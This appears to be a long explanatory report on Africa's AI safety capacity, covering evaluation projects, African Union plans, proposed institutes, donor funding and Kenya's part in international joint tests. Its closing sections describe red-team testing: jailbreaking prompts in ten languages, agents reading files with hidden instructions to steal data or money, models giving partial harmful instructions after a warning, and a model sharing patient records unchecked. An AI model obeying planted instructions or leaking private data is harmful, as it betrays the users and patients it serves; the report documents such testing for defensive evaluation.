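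The delay matters less in a clinic or welfare office, which will often use a cheaper model, so tests of last year's abilities would still be useful there. It matters more for biological or cyber threats, because the main concern is the first model with a dangerous ability, and a test a year later would come too late to affect its release.

### What African teams have tested so far

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Most of them dealt with language ability, medical accuracy or safe answers in African languages. One, Uhura, tested models' scientific knowledge and truthfulness. Jonas Kgomo of the Equiano Institute and Imaan Khadir of AI Safety South Africa seem to be among its co-authors.

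Adan and colleagues asked who designed each test and who controlled the computers and access to the models. Africans led the design in eight projects but also controlled these resources in only two, a Ugandan study of speech recognition and a South African study of sentiment in text. Uhura tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI.

Ireri and colleagues recommend applying for such grants, but Adan and colleagues point out that the credits run out and the provider decides whether to renew them. Adan and colleagues' evidence comes from published documents. It shows dependence on providers, but not that any company has used that dependence to influence a result.

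Cheaper computing alone would not put African institutions in charge of testing. A team in Barcelona used one consumer graphics card to test AI on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria. African clinicians collected images, but no African institution designed the test or analysed the results.

Kenya took part in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran the models. AI systems marked the answers and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Akinode and colleagues also found that automated judges agreed with people less often in languages with little digital text. African evaluations will therefore need human markers, a cost that Ireri and colleagues leave out of their estimates.

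None of the twelve projects had all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and funding for several years. Adan and colleagues report that what they call Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no sign of dedicated computers. Segun and colleagues had found no safety institute anywhere in Africa in August 2025.

Work on African languages has continued since Ireri and colleagues published their paper. Besides TukaBench, safety research now includes UbuntuGuard and *AfriGuard* (2026). The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* is a particularly large collection from GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, and Zindi, an African network of data scientists. Its 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, of which 4,216 passed the checks. Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba make up 69% of the final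 set, which is far from the coverage of 25 or more languages that Segun and colleagues want.

The GSMA collection covers cybersecurity, extremism and unsafe medical advice, all of which could contribute to severe harm. It shows that a model will reliably give a bad answer, which is evidence of a hazard, but it doesn't measure how many people would act on the answer or who could stop them. GSMA relied on AI judges, so the weakness in automated marking may affect its results too.

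Audits of systems already in use are closer to real conditions. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments carried out with the German development agency GIZ in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They covered bias, privacy, reliability, governance, and security and misuse, but had no separate category for catastrophic harm.

The African test that came closest to examining a catastrophic danger predates Ireri and colleagues' paper. According to Research ICT Africa, Akogo, the researcher behind a biological AI system called Moremi Bio Agent, prompted it to design toxic substances with no safeguards in place. In Ireri and colleagues' terms, this tested the hazard but not the vulnerability or the exposure.

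## What do they want African governments to build?

Most of the proposals involve a body that would test AI systems for the whole continent and advise governments on the results. In an August 2025 white paper, Segun and colleagues call for an African AI safety institute, human rights safeguards, public education, a warning system for AI-made disinformation and a yearly African Union (AU) forum. The AU had promised parts of this a year earlier. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) suggested a task force under the new Africa AI Council, which they thought would be a quicker route. As of December 2026, neither a continental institute nor a task force appears to exist.

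### What the white paper counts as a safety risk

Segun and colleagues first link AI safety to frontier models, then adopt a broader definition that covers significant threats that any AI system poses to the security of people and the environment.

They sort the risks into the three classes of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*:

- **Malicious use** is deliberate misuse. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.
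- **Malfunction** is harm from technical faults. Meta's moderation software failed to flag hate speech and violent posts in Ethiopia during the Tigray war.
- **Systemic risk** comes from the effects of AI on society as a whole. The telecoms company MTN introduced a chatbot called Zigi to handle customers' questions, which affected the number of people working in its call centres. The white paper gives no figure.

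Only the Ghanaian case clearly involves a frontier model. "Loss of control" appears in one heading, but the paragraphs below it are about drones, mercenaries and extremist groups. The survey of risks does not cover biological weapons. The proposals therefore mostly address harms that ILINA's researchers would not call severe.

### The five proposals

Segun and colleagues begin with human rights. They want governments to pass laws that protect people from harmful AI and to involve affected communities in decisions about its design and use. The white paper does not name a regulator or court to enforce this, or explain how an African law would bind a developer in California. It does offer a starting point, since 36 of the continent's 54 countries have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

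The African AI safety institute would test models developed on the continent, study large-scale risks there and work out policies to reduce them. It would set up local teams to deal with particular problems, such as misinformation, and would argue for African priorities at international meetings. Some existing institutes are part of a government department and others are independent, but Segun and colleagues do not say which the African institute should be. They also do not specify its host, budget, number of staff or the legal act that would create it. The legal basis matters most, because without one the institute could warn people about a dangerous model but could not make a company withdraw it.

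For public education, the white paper suggests free online courses in plain language, lessons on AI risk in schools and colleges, and campaigns by civil society groups. There is some demand for this, judging by the Global Center on AI Governance's oversubscribed course in responsible AI. Segun and colleagues set no target for how many people to reach and don't say who would train the teachers. School curricula are usually set nationally, so each country's education ministry would have to agree separately.

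The warning system is the most technically difficult proposal. Software would scan social media, messaging services and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread, and people with local knowledge would help interpret the results. Tests in at least 25 African languages would measure the software's accuracy in each. Journalists, peace-building groups and the authorities would receive alerts. The developers would also release open datasets and models, which could help other researchers working on languages such as Oromo.

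Segun and colleagues do not say who would run this system or how it would read private messages. The same software could help a government find its critics. Elsewhere in their paper, they report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts it disliked. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu (2026) describe how, during Kenya's 2024 protests against a tax bill, networks of accounts promoted the government's side with AI-generated images and the government ordered an internet shutdown. Whoever ran a warning system would need to be able to refuse requests from governments like these.

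The last proposal is an annual forum on AI safety and security for all 55 AU member states. The AU Commission, which runs the union day to day, would lead it, and its first mandate would last at least ten years. The forum would publish a yearly report on AI safety in Africa, draft model regulations, and work with Interpol and United Nations bodies on cybercrime. It would also negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the continent for fairer terms and stronger safeguards.

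Companies would probably take 55 countries more seriously than one. But a forum that meets once a year cannot carry on a negotiation, so it would need permanent staff, and the white paper gives no budget for them. The paper also doesn't specify whether member states would have to accept the terms the forum agreed to.

### What the African Union had already promised

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. It is mainly a plan for economic development, but the eleventh of its fifteen areas of action is to adopt technical standards that keep AI systems safe and secure.

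The section on safety defines a safe and secure system as one that unauthorised people cannot get into, that has no data breaches, and whose operators quickly find and fix any breach that does happen. This definition is narrow because it covers only information security. A medical chatbot could meet it and still tell a nurse to give a fatal dose.

The AU then lists wider threats, citing a British government paper. They include fraud, images of child abuse, the loss of public trust in government, and generative AI inside weapons and critical infrastructure. It promises five actions in response:

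1. Set up an expert group to assess how AI affects peace and security in Africa.
2. Teach member states about AI, peace and security.
3. Designate a "centre of excellence on AI safety and security" to analyse risks to digital systems, politics and critical infrastructure.
4. Review and improve national cybersecurity.
5. Hold an annual conference on AI safety and security.

None of the five is meant to write the technical standards. Segun and colleagues report that the AU has since appointed an advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance. Their forum is a more permanent version of the promised conference. Their summary of the strategy leaves out the centre of excellence, although it is the strategy's closest equivalent to their own institute.

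The AU planned to designate its centres of excellence in 2025 and 2026, review progress in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028. It doesn't appear to have designated a centre for safety yet, and the first phase ends this month. The strategy contains no budget, but it says that the AU and its members will invest and look for partners to provide more.

The AU strategy mentions catastrophic risk in only one line, in its section on diplomacy, which gives the AU Commission the job of leading Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU therefore treats extreme risks as a subject for international meetings, with no plan to study them in Africa. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* sorts the strategy's risks into four groups: environmental damage, harm to whole systems such as democracy, structural problems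 such as cyberattacks and job losses, and threats to African values. The submission's examples do not include a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

Grace Chege of the ILINA Program criticised the strategy in September 2024, two months after its adoption, in an article with the phrase "concrete safety proposals or high-tech hype" in its title. Segun and colleagues cite the article for the point that the AU recognises dangers such as disinformation but gives little attention to technical measures against them, such as reliable detection systems. A year later, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly complained that the strategy endorses transparency without much detail on how to achieve it.

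The criticism is fair for the section on safety, where most of the actions are meetings, reviews or appointments. The lack of detail makes it hard to tell whether a government has complied, since any ministry that has held a workshop could say it is following the strategy. A strategy for 55 countries is perhaps not the place for software specifications, though, and the AU asked its Commission to write a separate five-year implementation plan.

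### The task force and the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek and colleagues published their proposal in May 2025, three months before the white paper. Wiaterek and Abungu also signed the white paper, so they probably see the two plans as compatible.

Under their plan, the Africa AI Council would first bring together a temporary working group of African experts, which could start at once. The group would agree on a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI systems used in Africa meet safety standards, and to research how the risks show up in particular countries. Wiaterek and colleagues think the lack of such research is one of the main things holding governments back.

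They leave the Council to decide who should host the task force, how to recruit its staff and how independent it should be. The proposal also has no budget. They suggest building on existing groups, including the ILINA Program, the Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute. Abungu coordinates ILINA and so has an interest in this advice, but few other groups on the continent could do the work.

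Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments that began in Kigali, started the Africa AI Council, which is not an AU body. A summit in Kigali endorsed the Council in April 2025. According to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), Smart Africa formally established it that November, after choosing its members with the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. The Council makes recommendations and cannot regulate.

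Seven of its 15 members are government ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the phone company Orange, the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, and Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Languages Hub. No member comes from the frontier safety groups in Nairobi or Cape Town.

So far the Council does not seem to have acted on the proposal. Its six themes are infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance. Smart Africa was already closing nominations for the working groups by September 2025, according to iAfrica. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reported in March that the members had met in person for the first time. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes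 a new scheme, announced on 1 December, in which outside experts will help the working groups with specific problems. There are still six groups, and none is on safety. The governance group could take it up, but there is no clear sign that it has.

The Council has ignored the idea despite knowing about it. Qhala, a Kenyan-led technology firm, helps run the Council's secretariat, and Kojo Apeagyei of Qhala co-wrote the white paper. ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* reports that Qhala raised money from the Gates Foundation for the Council's strategic plan and is working on a framework for a pan-African AI research centre. The centre's reported purpose is general research, though it might one day test models.

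Wiaterek and colleagues expected the Council to focus on innovation and avoid supporting heavy regulation, and they were probably right. Smart Africa chose the Council's members after they wrote, and the membership creates another problem. If the task force tested models from Google or Microsoft, it would report to a body on which both companies sit.

### One institute, many institutes or a network

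The idea of an African institute predates the white paper. Segun and colleagues trace it to an article by Rumman Chowdhury in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024. That December, Afrika Technopolicy's *Towards tech self determination* (2024) argued that founding one would show that Africans intend to shape technology themselves. The institute it proposed would study racial bias and the effects of AI on culture, an even broader remit than in the white paper.

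The best argument for a single institute is that few people in Africa work mainly on frontier safety, and even one institute would have to compete for them. Orembo, writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2026, argues that 54 countries with such different resources could not each build a sophisticated testing laboratory. Orembo wants a regional institute that works through the AU, draws on the continental strategy and the AU's data policy framework, and includes civil society groups, because they often hear about harms before officials do. Languages such as Hausa and Swahili also cross borders, so Nigeria and Niger have little reason to each pay for the same Hausa test.

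Wiaterek and colleagues also think a regional task force could begin sooner than national AI governance plans, which often take 12 to 24 months or longer. The Africa AI Council's own history gives reason to doubt this. The council first met in person about 11 months after its endorsement in Kigali, and 19 months after the proposal it has no safety group. Regional bodies need the agreement of many governments, which can take longer than setting up a small office in one ministry.

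National bodies also have powers that a continental one would lack. A health ministry can refuse to license a diagnostic tool, and a data protection authority may be able to fine the company that sells it. The AU strategy gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for implementing it, so a continental institute would still depend on them to act on its findings. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*), and Eswatini has opened an AI standards centre (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

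Tombe and Kilungu want national institutions for a different reason. They think the state is often the one misusing AI, so each country needs a body that can hold its own government to account. They found that the independent oversight bodies the AU strategy calls for did not yet exist in April 2026. Kenya's AI task force, the working group in Mauritius and the national councils in Egypt and Zambia all belong to government and have limited mandates. Where money is short, Tombe and Kilungu suggest making an existing institution independent enough to do the job.

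A continental institute might be harder for one president to silence, but the African Union is made up of governments, and they could all prefer that it did not investigate police cameras. This may be a reason to keep technical testing separate from investigating how governments use AI against their citizens. Governments can share technical work, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, without much embarrassment. Investigating a government's use of AI against its citizens needs a court or commission with legal powers in that country.

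In rough outline, Wiaterek and colleagues expect their task force to help countries set up their own safety units, then become a forum where those units compare results. Such a network could start with one well-equipped centre and a few national regulators willing to use its findings.

The strategy lets the AU "designate" a centre, which could mean giving the role to an existing university group instead of founding a new one. The African Hub in Cape Town would be an obvious candidate because it already plans to train people in red-teaming, but it would need partners who work in French, Arabic and Portuguese to represent the whole continent.

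### Could an African institute test frontier systems?

Segun and colleagues acknowledge that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. They say only that the institute "should work to secure access to advanced compute", without saying who would provide it. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* is harsher, concluding that Africa's ambitions to govern AI will stay aspirational without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing.

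The shortage of computing power matters less for many tests, because testers can use a commercial model over the internet. The model runs on the company's computers, and the tester pays only the fees. An institute would need much more computing power to retrain open models, study their internal workings or run a large model itself.

Access to models is the harder problem, and the white paper does not discuss it. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but the most important tests for catastrophic risk happen before release, sometimes on versions without the usual safeguards. Orembo points out that even the established institutes get this access through voluntary arrangements with the companies. Companies can refuse an African institute more easily than they can refuse the British government.

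Companies would also ask whether the institute could keep their secrets. Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report that China had spied on conversations at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China denied. They use it to warn against dependence on foreign technology, but the allegation would also worry a company thinking of sharing an unreleased model with an AU body.

The proposers' best answer is for African governments to act together and through international networks. The white paper's forum could include early access in its negotiations, and an institute could build on Kenya's place in the network of safety institutes. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries in such networks receive information about risks that nobody would otherwise share with them. If a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, an African institute would probably learn of it from Britain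 or the United States, and would have to trust the people who ran the test.

It could find other dangers by itself. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel's report of AI systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" and mixed up categories of disease. Testers can catch mistakes like these with an ordinary paid account and nurses who speak both languages. The established institutes concentrate on the dangerous abilities of frontier models, so they have little reason to look for such mistakes.

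## Who pays for the work?

Foreign governments and foundations pay for most of this work. Canadian and British aid supports the African Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance. Donors concerned with catastrophic risk support AI Safety South Africa and the ILINA Program. The volunteer groups in East Africa and Nigeria have very little money. The published amounts are small, and the largest single grant AI Safety South Africa has disclosed is $134,000.

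### Aid money from Canada and Britain

AI4D, the programme behind the African Hub, began in 2020 as a five-year partnership between Canada's IDRC and Sweden's aid agency. Their CAD 20 million paid for policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local projects, according to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*. Britain announced at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that it was joining. That commitment was worth £38 million, according to AI4D. A further £20 million in 2024 extended the programme to the Indo-Pacific.

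These announcements add up to £58 million. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review of the programme, gives a total of £63.6 million for April 2024 to March 2029. Britain pays £53 million of that, or about five-sixths.

Neither government appears to have published the hub's share, but grants to similar AI4D laboratories suggest the scale. IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab* lists CAD 1 million over four years for a laboratory in Uganda, and IDRC's *AI4D-FCDO Labs* lists the same for one in Rwanda. The Cape Town grant could be larger or smaller, because the hub is the first AI4D laboratory devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. At CAD 250,000 a year, the hub would have little left for specialised chips after paying staff and students.

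Larger sums are sometimes mentioned alongside the hub but fund another project. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* covers both the hub and a £2.75 million alliance that will study which AI tools work in poorer countries. FCDO is giving the alliance £1 million.

It is less clear who paid for the white paper by Segun and colleagues. The Global Center on AI Governance describes the paper in its annual report without naming a funder. AI4D probably supported it at least indirectly, since the programme pays for the center's two flagship projects and an IDRC employee co-wrote the paper. The first edition of one of those projects, the center's human rights index, cost CAD 2,998,974, according to IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

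### Donors concerned with catastrophic risk

The US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is one of the largest donors in AI safety and funded Abungu's early fellowship in Kenya. Its technical safety team gave $40 million in 2024 and expected to give more than $130 million in 2025, according to the organisation's job advert *Technical AI Safety Grantmaker* (2025).

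AI Safety South Africa had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy by about September 2025, when it listed its grants in an appeal on Manifund. That is less than 0.1% of what Open Philanthropy's technical team expected to give that year, though a different team may have made the grant.

The group's largest grant was $134,000 from the British government's AI Security Institute, for research on the science of evaluations. The group's other funding was for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that the group found another $35,000, though the group expected it to drop that condition. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also contributed, and the company Lambda provided computing power, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

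| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Research on evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 (pledged) | Fellowship |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | Fellowship |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Unknown | Fellowship |
| Public donors on Manifund | At least $2,530 | Fellowship |

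These are the group's own figures, apart from the last two rows, and it may have received other grants since.

African groups can apply for more of this money. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, listed as *Request for Proposals*, accepted applications from anywhere in the world until January 2026. It covered research, training programmes and general support for organisations, so ILINA's work would have fitted it well.

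### What a fellow costs

ILINA asked donors on Manifund for $12,000 for each junior research fellow, plus money for conference travel and shared workplaces. Abungu wanted the stipends to match those of other fellowships on existential risk. Manifund approved the request, but the total raised is unknown.

AI Safety South Africa estimated that supporting one fellow in Cape Town for three months would cost about $20,500. The dollar figures below are calculated from its percentages of that total.

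| Item | Share | Amount per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation and meals | 14% | $2,870 |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | 8% | $1,640 |
| Reserve | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Other overheads | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Office space and memorabilia | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |

The two figures are not directly comparable because ILINA's $12,000 covers only the stipend. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, a listing on the main effective altruism website, gives the Cape Town stipend as $3,000 a month. ILINA's stipend would come to the same monthly rate if it covered only the four-month project, but to $1,500 a month if it also covered the seminar and the break between them.

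The Cape Town organisers had enough money for six fellows when they made their appeal. At the estimated amount per fellow, the ten who took part would have cost about $205,000. The public gave little of this. Hyams's Manifund account shows gifts of $2,500, $20 and $10 to the appeal, then a withdrawal of the full $2,530, about an eighth of the cost of one fellow.

Smaller groups have done worse. AI Safety Nigeria asked for $2,500, less than one month's stipend in Cape Town, to run its monthly training series. In January 2026, with 28 days left, it had raised nothing, according to Manifund's *Learn & Launch*. Manifund returns donors' pledges when a project misses its minimum. The Equiano Institute's earlier appeal on Manifund also fell far short.

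Short events may be a cheaper way to find new people. Condor Camp South Africa had 24 participants in November 2024. Its organisers reported on Manifund that a third of them later applied for entry-level positions and that some founded the first AI safety groups at the University of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch University. Another two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. These numbers are small and self-reported, and some participants might have done the same without the camp.

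### How fiscal sponsorship works

Donations made through the page *Cape Institute for Safe AI*, apparently the new name of AI Safety South Africa, go to Ashgro Inc, a US non-profit that acts as the group's fiscal sponsor. Ashgro takes legal responsibility for the money, deducts a fee, and pays the group's bills or passes the rest on to the group.

Receiving grants through a US charity suits American donors, who can usually give to one with less legal work than to a foreign group. It also lets a small team start work before it has set up its own charity and accounting system. The fellowship in Cape Town paid 8% of its budget for this arrangement. For ten fellows, that would be about $16,400, which is most of the cost of funding one more.

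ILINA's sponsor, BERI, aims to reduce existential risks and mainly serves university research groups. Open Philanthropy has given BERI $100,000 for general support, so the same donor has funded both ILINA's coordinator and the charity that handles ILINA's money.

Fiscal sponsorship also makes the groups' finances harder to follow. A US charity normally files one annual return covering all the projects it hosts, and an outsider can't tell from it how much a single project received or spent.

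### Companies, foundations and African money

The Global Center has a wider range of funders than the other groups. Besides IDRC, FCDO and the Canadian government, it lists the Gates Foundation, the German agency GIZ, South Africa's Department of Science, Technology and Innovation, and Luminate, a foundation set up by Pam Omidyar and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar.

The Global Center on AI Governance lists Google and Meta as partners, although both have commissioned work from it. In 2025 Google commissioned a white paper on cloud policy, a training toolkit for data protection authorities, and model rules for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Meta commissioned a report that year on how countries in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye could bring their AI rules closer together. In 2024 the center produced a study of AI in Africa with Meta,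 according to its *Annual Report 2024*.

The Gates Foundation's best-known funding in this area, $7.5 million, went to 50 projects in Africa, Asia and South America that tried generative AI on problems such as health care. The center received none of that money, but it led a network of experts who advised the projects on ethics and gender, then wrote a report on whether the tools were useful and safe. The center's annual reports don't list what it received for this work or what the two companies paid.

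South Africa's science department is the only African government body known to fund any of these groups. It supports the Global Center, which does not state the amount or purpose. The University of Cape Town, a public university, provided facilities and research positions for the fellowship and hosts the hub. The Global Center, AI Safety South Africa and the fellowship's organisers have not named any African foundation among their funders, though one could be supporting a smaller group.

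### Do donors set the agenda?

Each group's research closely matches its donors' priorities. IDRC lists bias, gender inequality, job losses and government surveillance as the risks of AI, and the hub's main current project is about harm to women and girls. Coefficient Giving funds work on catastrophic risk, and ILINA tells donors that its fellows study catastrophic risk.

The University of Cape Town's *Join us for the launch of the African Hub on AI Safety* (2025) and IDRC's later announcement both promise to strengthen "democratic resilience, peace, and inclusive development", with the phrase differing only by a comma. IDRC may have borrowed the phrase from the university, or the partners may have written it together.

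Donors may mostly be choosing groups that already agree with them. The Global Center was working on human rights and gender before the hub existed, and its account of the year puts the white paper before the hub grant. ILINA's early programme came from effective altruism, a movement already worried about AI. ILINA did drop animal welfare as a topic between 2024 and 2025, but Open Philanthropy also funds work on farm animals, so its priorities alone would not explain the change.

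Funders' choice of projects still affects what gets studied. AI4D's two goals are to shape policy on responsible AI and to spread useful AI applications. A researcher in Cape Town who wanted to study how people might lose control of an advanced AI system would struggle to fit the project to either goal, though the Cape Town hub's planned course in technical safety suggests some flexibility.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship is the clearest case of direct influence. AI Safety South Africa told donors that one aim was to "channel talent into research domains identified by CAIF", the Cooperative AI Foundation. Most fellows had to work on those topics, though funders who wanted something else could pay for a place on a separate track. The foundation also found mentors and had two staff members on the advisory committee, one of whom, Lewis Hammond, co-wrote the Habermolt paper. The foundation's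 involvement probably helped the fellows produce good work quickly, but it also helps explain why the fellowship's two papers are not about Africa.

Company money raises a different concern because the funder may have a stake in the policy being studied. Google sells cloud services and paid for advice on cloud policy. Meta operates in dozens of countries and would save money if those countries' rules were more alike. There is no sign that either company changed the center's conclusions. The center also used Luminate's money to produce a report on technology and inequality in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, in which it calls for laws that reflect the experience of workers and activists.

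The groups themselves say little about donor influence. The Global Center calls itself independent and says its online magazine, *The Algorithmic Review*, values intellectual independence over paid content. The ILINA Program hoped to influence donors, and its 2025 brief for fellows named them, along with governments and researchers, among the decision makers it wanted to help understand the risks.

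IDRC also funds a project at the African Union's development agency that helps member states use AI responsibly, according to AI4D's *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States*. If officials and researchers both talk about "responsible AI" more than catastrophic risk, their shared donor may be part of the reason.

### What depends on a single donor

The Global Center's three largest projects, including the hub, rely on IDRC and FCDO, whose budgets are both shrinking. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, reports that FCDO's programme budget will fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28.

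Canada's cuts are smaller. IDRC will lose $11.4 million in the financial year that began in April 2026, and $23.5 million a year within five years, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), a Canadian newspaper. The larger cut is about 15% of the $159.4 million IDRC received in 2025/26. Neither government is known to have cut AI4D itself. But the hub's three-year plan runs into 2028, after most of the British cuts, so the hub may struggle to get a second grant.

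AI Safety South Africa depends less on a single donor than the fellowship does. Its largest donor provided only about a third of the funding it had disclosed in 2025, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation had pledged $100,000 of the fellowship's first $130,000. The foundation also supplied the research direction and mentors, so a second round without the foundation would need a new programme as well as new money.

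The British government funds both strands of South African work. FCDO funds the hub, and the AI Security Institute funds AI Safety South Africa's research on evaluations. The two grants come from separate budgets, so the aid cuts need not affect the AI Security Institute's grant, but a government decision to spend less on AI safety abroad could affect both.

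## What part do Africans play in international AI safety bodies?

Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenya's staff have written tests for the network and marked AI answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Other Africans advise the *International AI Safety Report*, sit on a United Nations (UN) scientific panel and speak at summits. It is much easier to show that they took part than that they changed what these bodies published.

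### How Kenya joined without an institute

Kenya was one of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists all ten. Germany and Italy had signed the statement behind the network and could have joined, but they were not founding members.

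Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya at the first meeting, in San Francisco that November. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* called Kenya the group's only African member. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* described joining as historic.

Kenya did not need a safety institute to join the network, because the network's founding statement covers both safety institutes and "government mandated offices" (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

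Later documents, however, credit work to "Kenya AISI", short for AI Safety Institute. A small government team using that name in the network could explain why Adan and colleagues mention a Kenyan institute when Segun and colleagues found none.

The members of Kenya's team appear to be Angela Kinuthia, Michael Michie, Stephanie Kasaon and Jean Wangari, who are listed together as contributors to two joint tests. Kasaon also co-wrote both of the African community's main papers, so at least one person from that community works directly on Kenya's contribution.

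Kenya is the only one of the African Union's 55 members with a seat in the network, and it represents only itself there. Six months after the San Francisco meeting, Wiaterek and colleagues still called Africa's exclusion from the network's discussions a "critical gap", overlooking Kenya, which had by then taken part in a joint test.

### What Kenya did in the joint tests

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026. Adan and colleagues went through the reports to find out what each member did.

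| Test | Subject | Who led and ran the main tests | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model on three standard tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) | Marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore (leaks and fraud), Britain (cybersecurity) | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and marked in Kiswahili, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

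In the first test, the American institute found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. No African institution is recorded as having taken part in that analysis.

#### Ten languages

The second test examined whether a model's safeguards hold for prompts in languages other than English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked the marks.

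Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but the results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then gave part of the instructions anyway. They also produced more invented or meaningless text in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu than in languages with more training data.

#### Agents and fraud

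The third test was harder because it looked at what AI agents do as well as what they write. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models simulated tools, such as email or a file reader, and tasks that could end in fraud or a leak of private information. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction, or did an innocent task without causing harm.

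Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks. France was the only other member, apart from the two leaders, to contribute new tasks.

In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 51% of all tasks and the smaller one 20%. Together they passed only 23% of the tasks with openly malicious requests. The larger model shared patient records with someone who claimed to need them for research, without checking who the person was or whether the patients had agreed. The smaller model kept to Kiswahili in only 74% of its answers, often slipping into English.

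These scores are hard to compare across languages because each country's team marked its own. On the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, the Kenyan team passed the larger model every time in Kiswahili. The Australian team passed the same model on 31% of them in English and 8% in Mandarin. The model may have missed the hidden instructions in Kiswahili, but the gap is so wide that the teams probably also applied the rules differently.

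Automated marking was no more reliable. The AI judges disagreed with the Kenyan markers on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks, while the Korean team found disagreement rates of 12% for fraud and 27% for leaks in Korean. Seah and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the disagreements are useful results. They are also good evidence for the Kenyan team's recommendation to hire Kiswahili-speaking markers.

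#### How much control did Kenya have?

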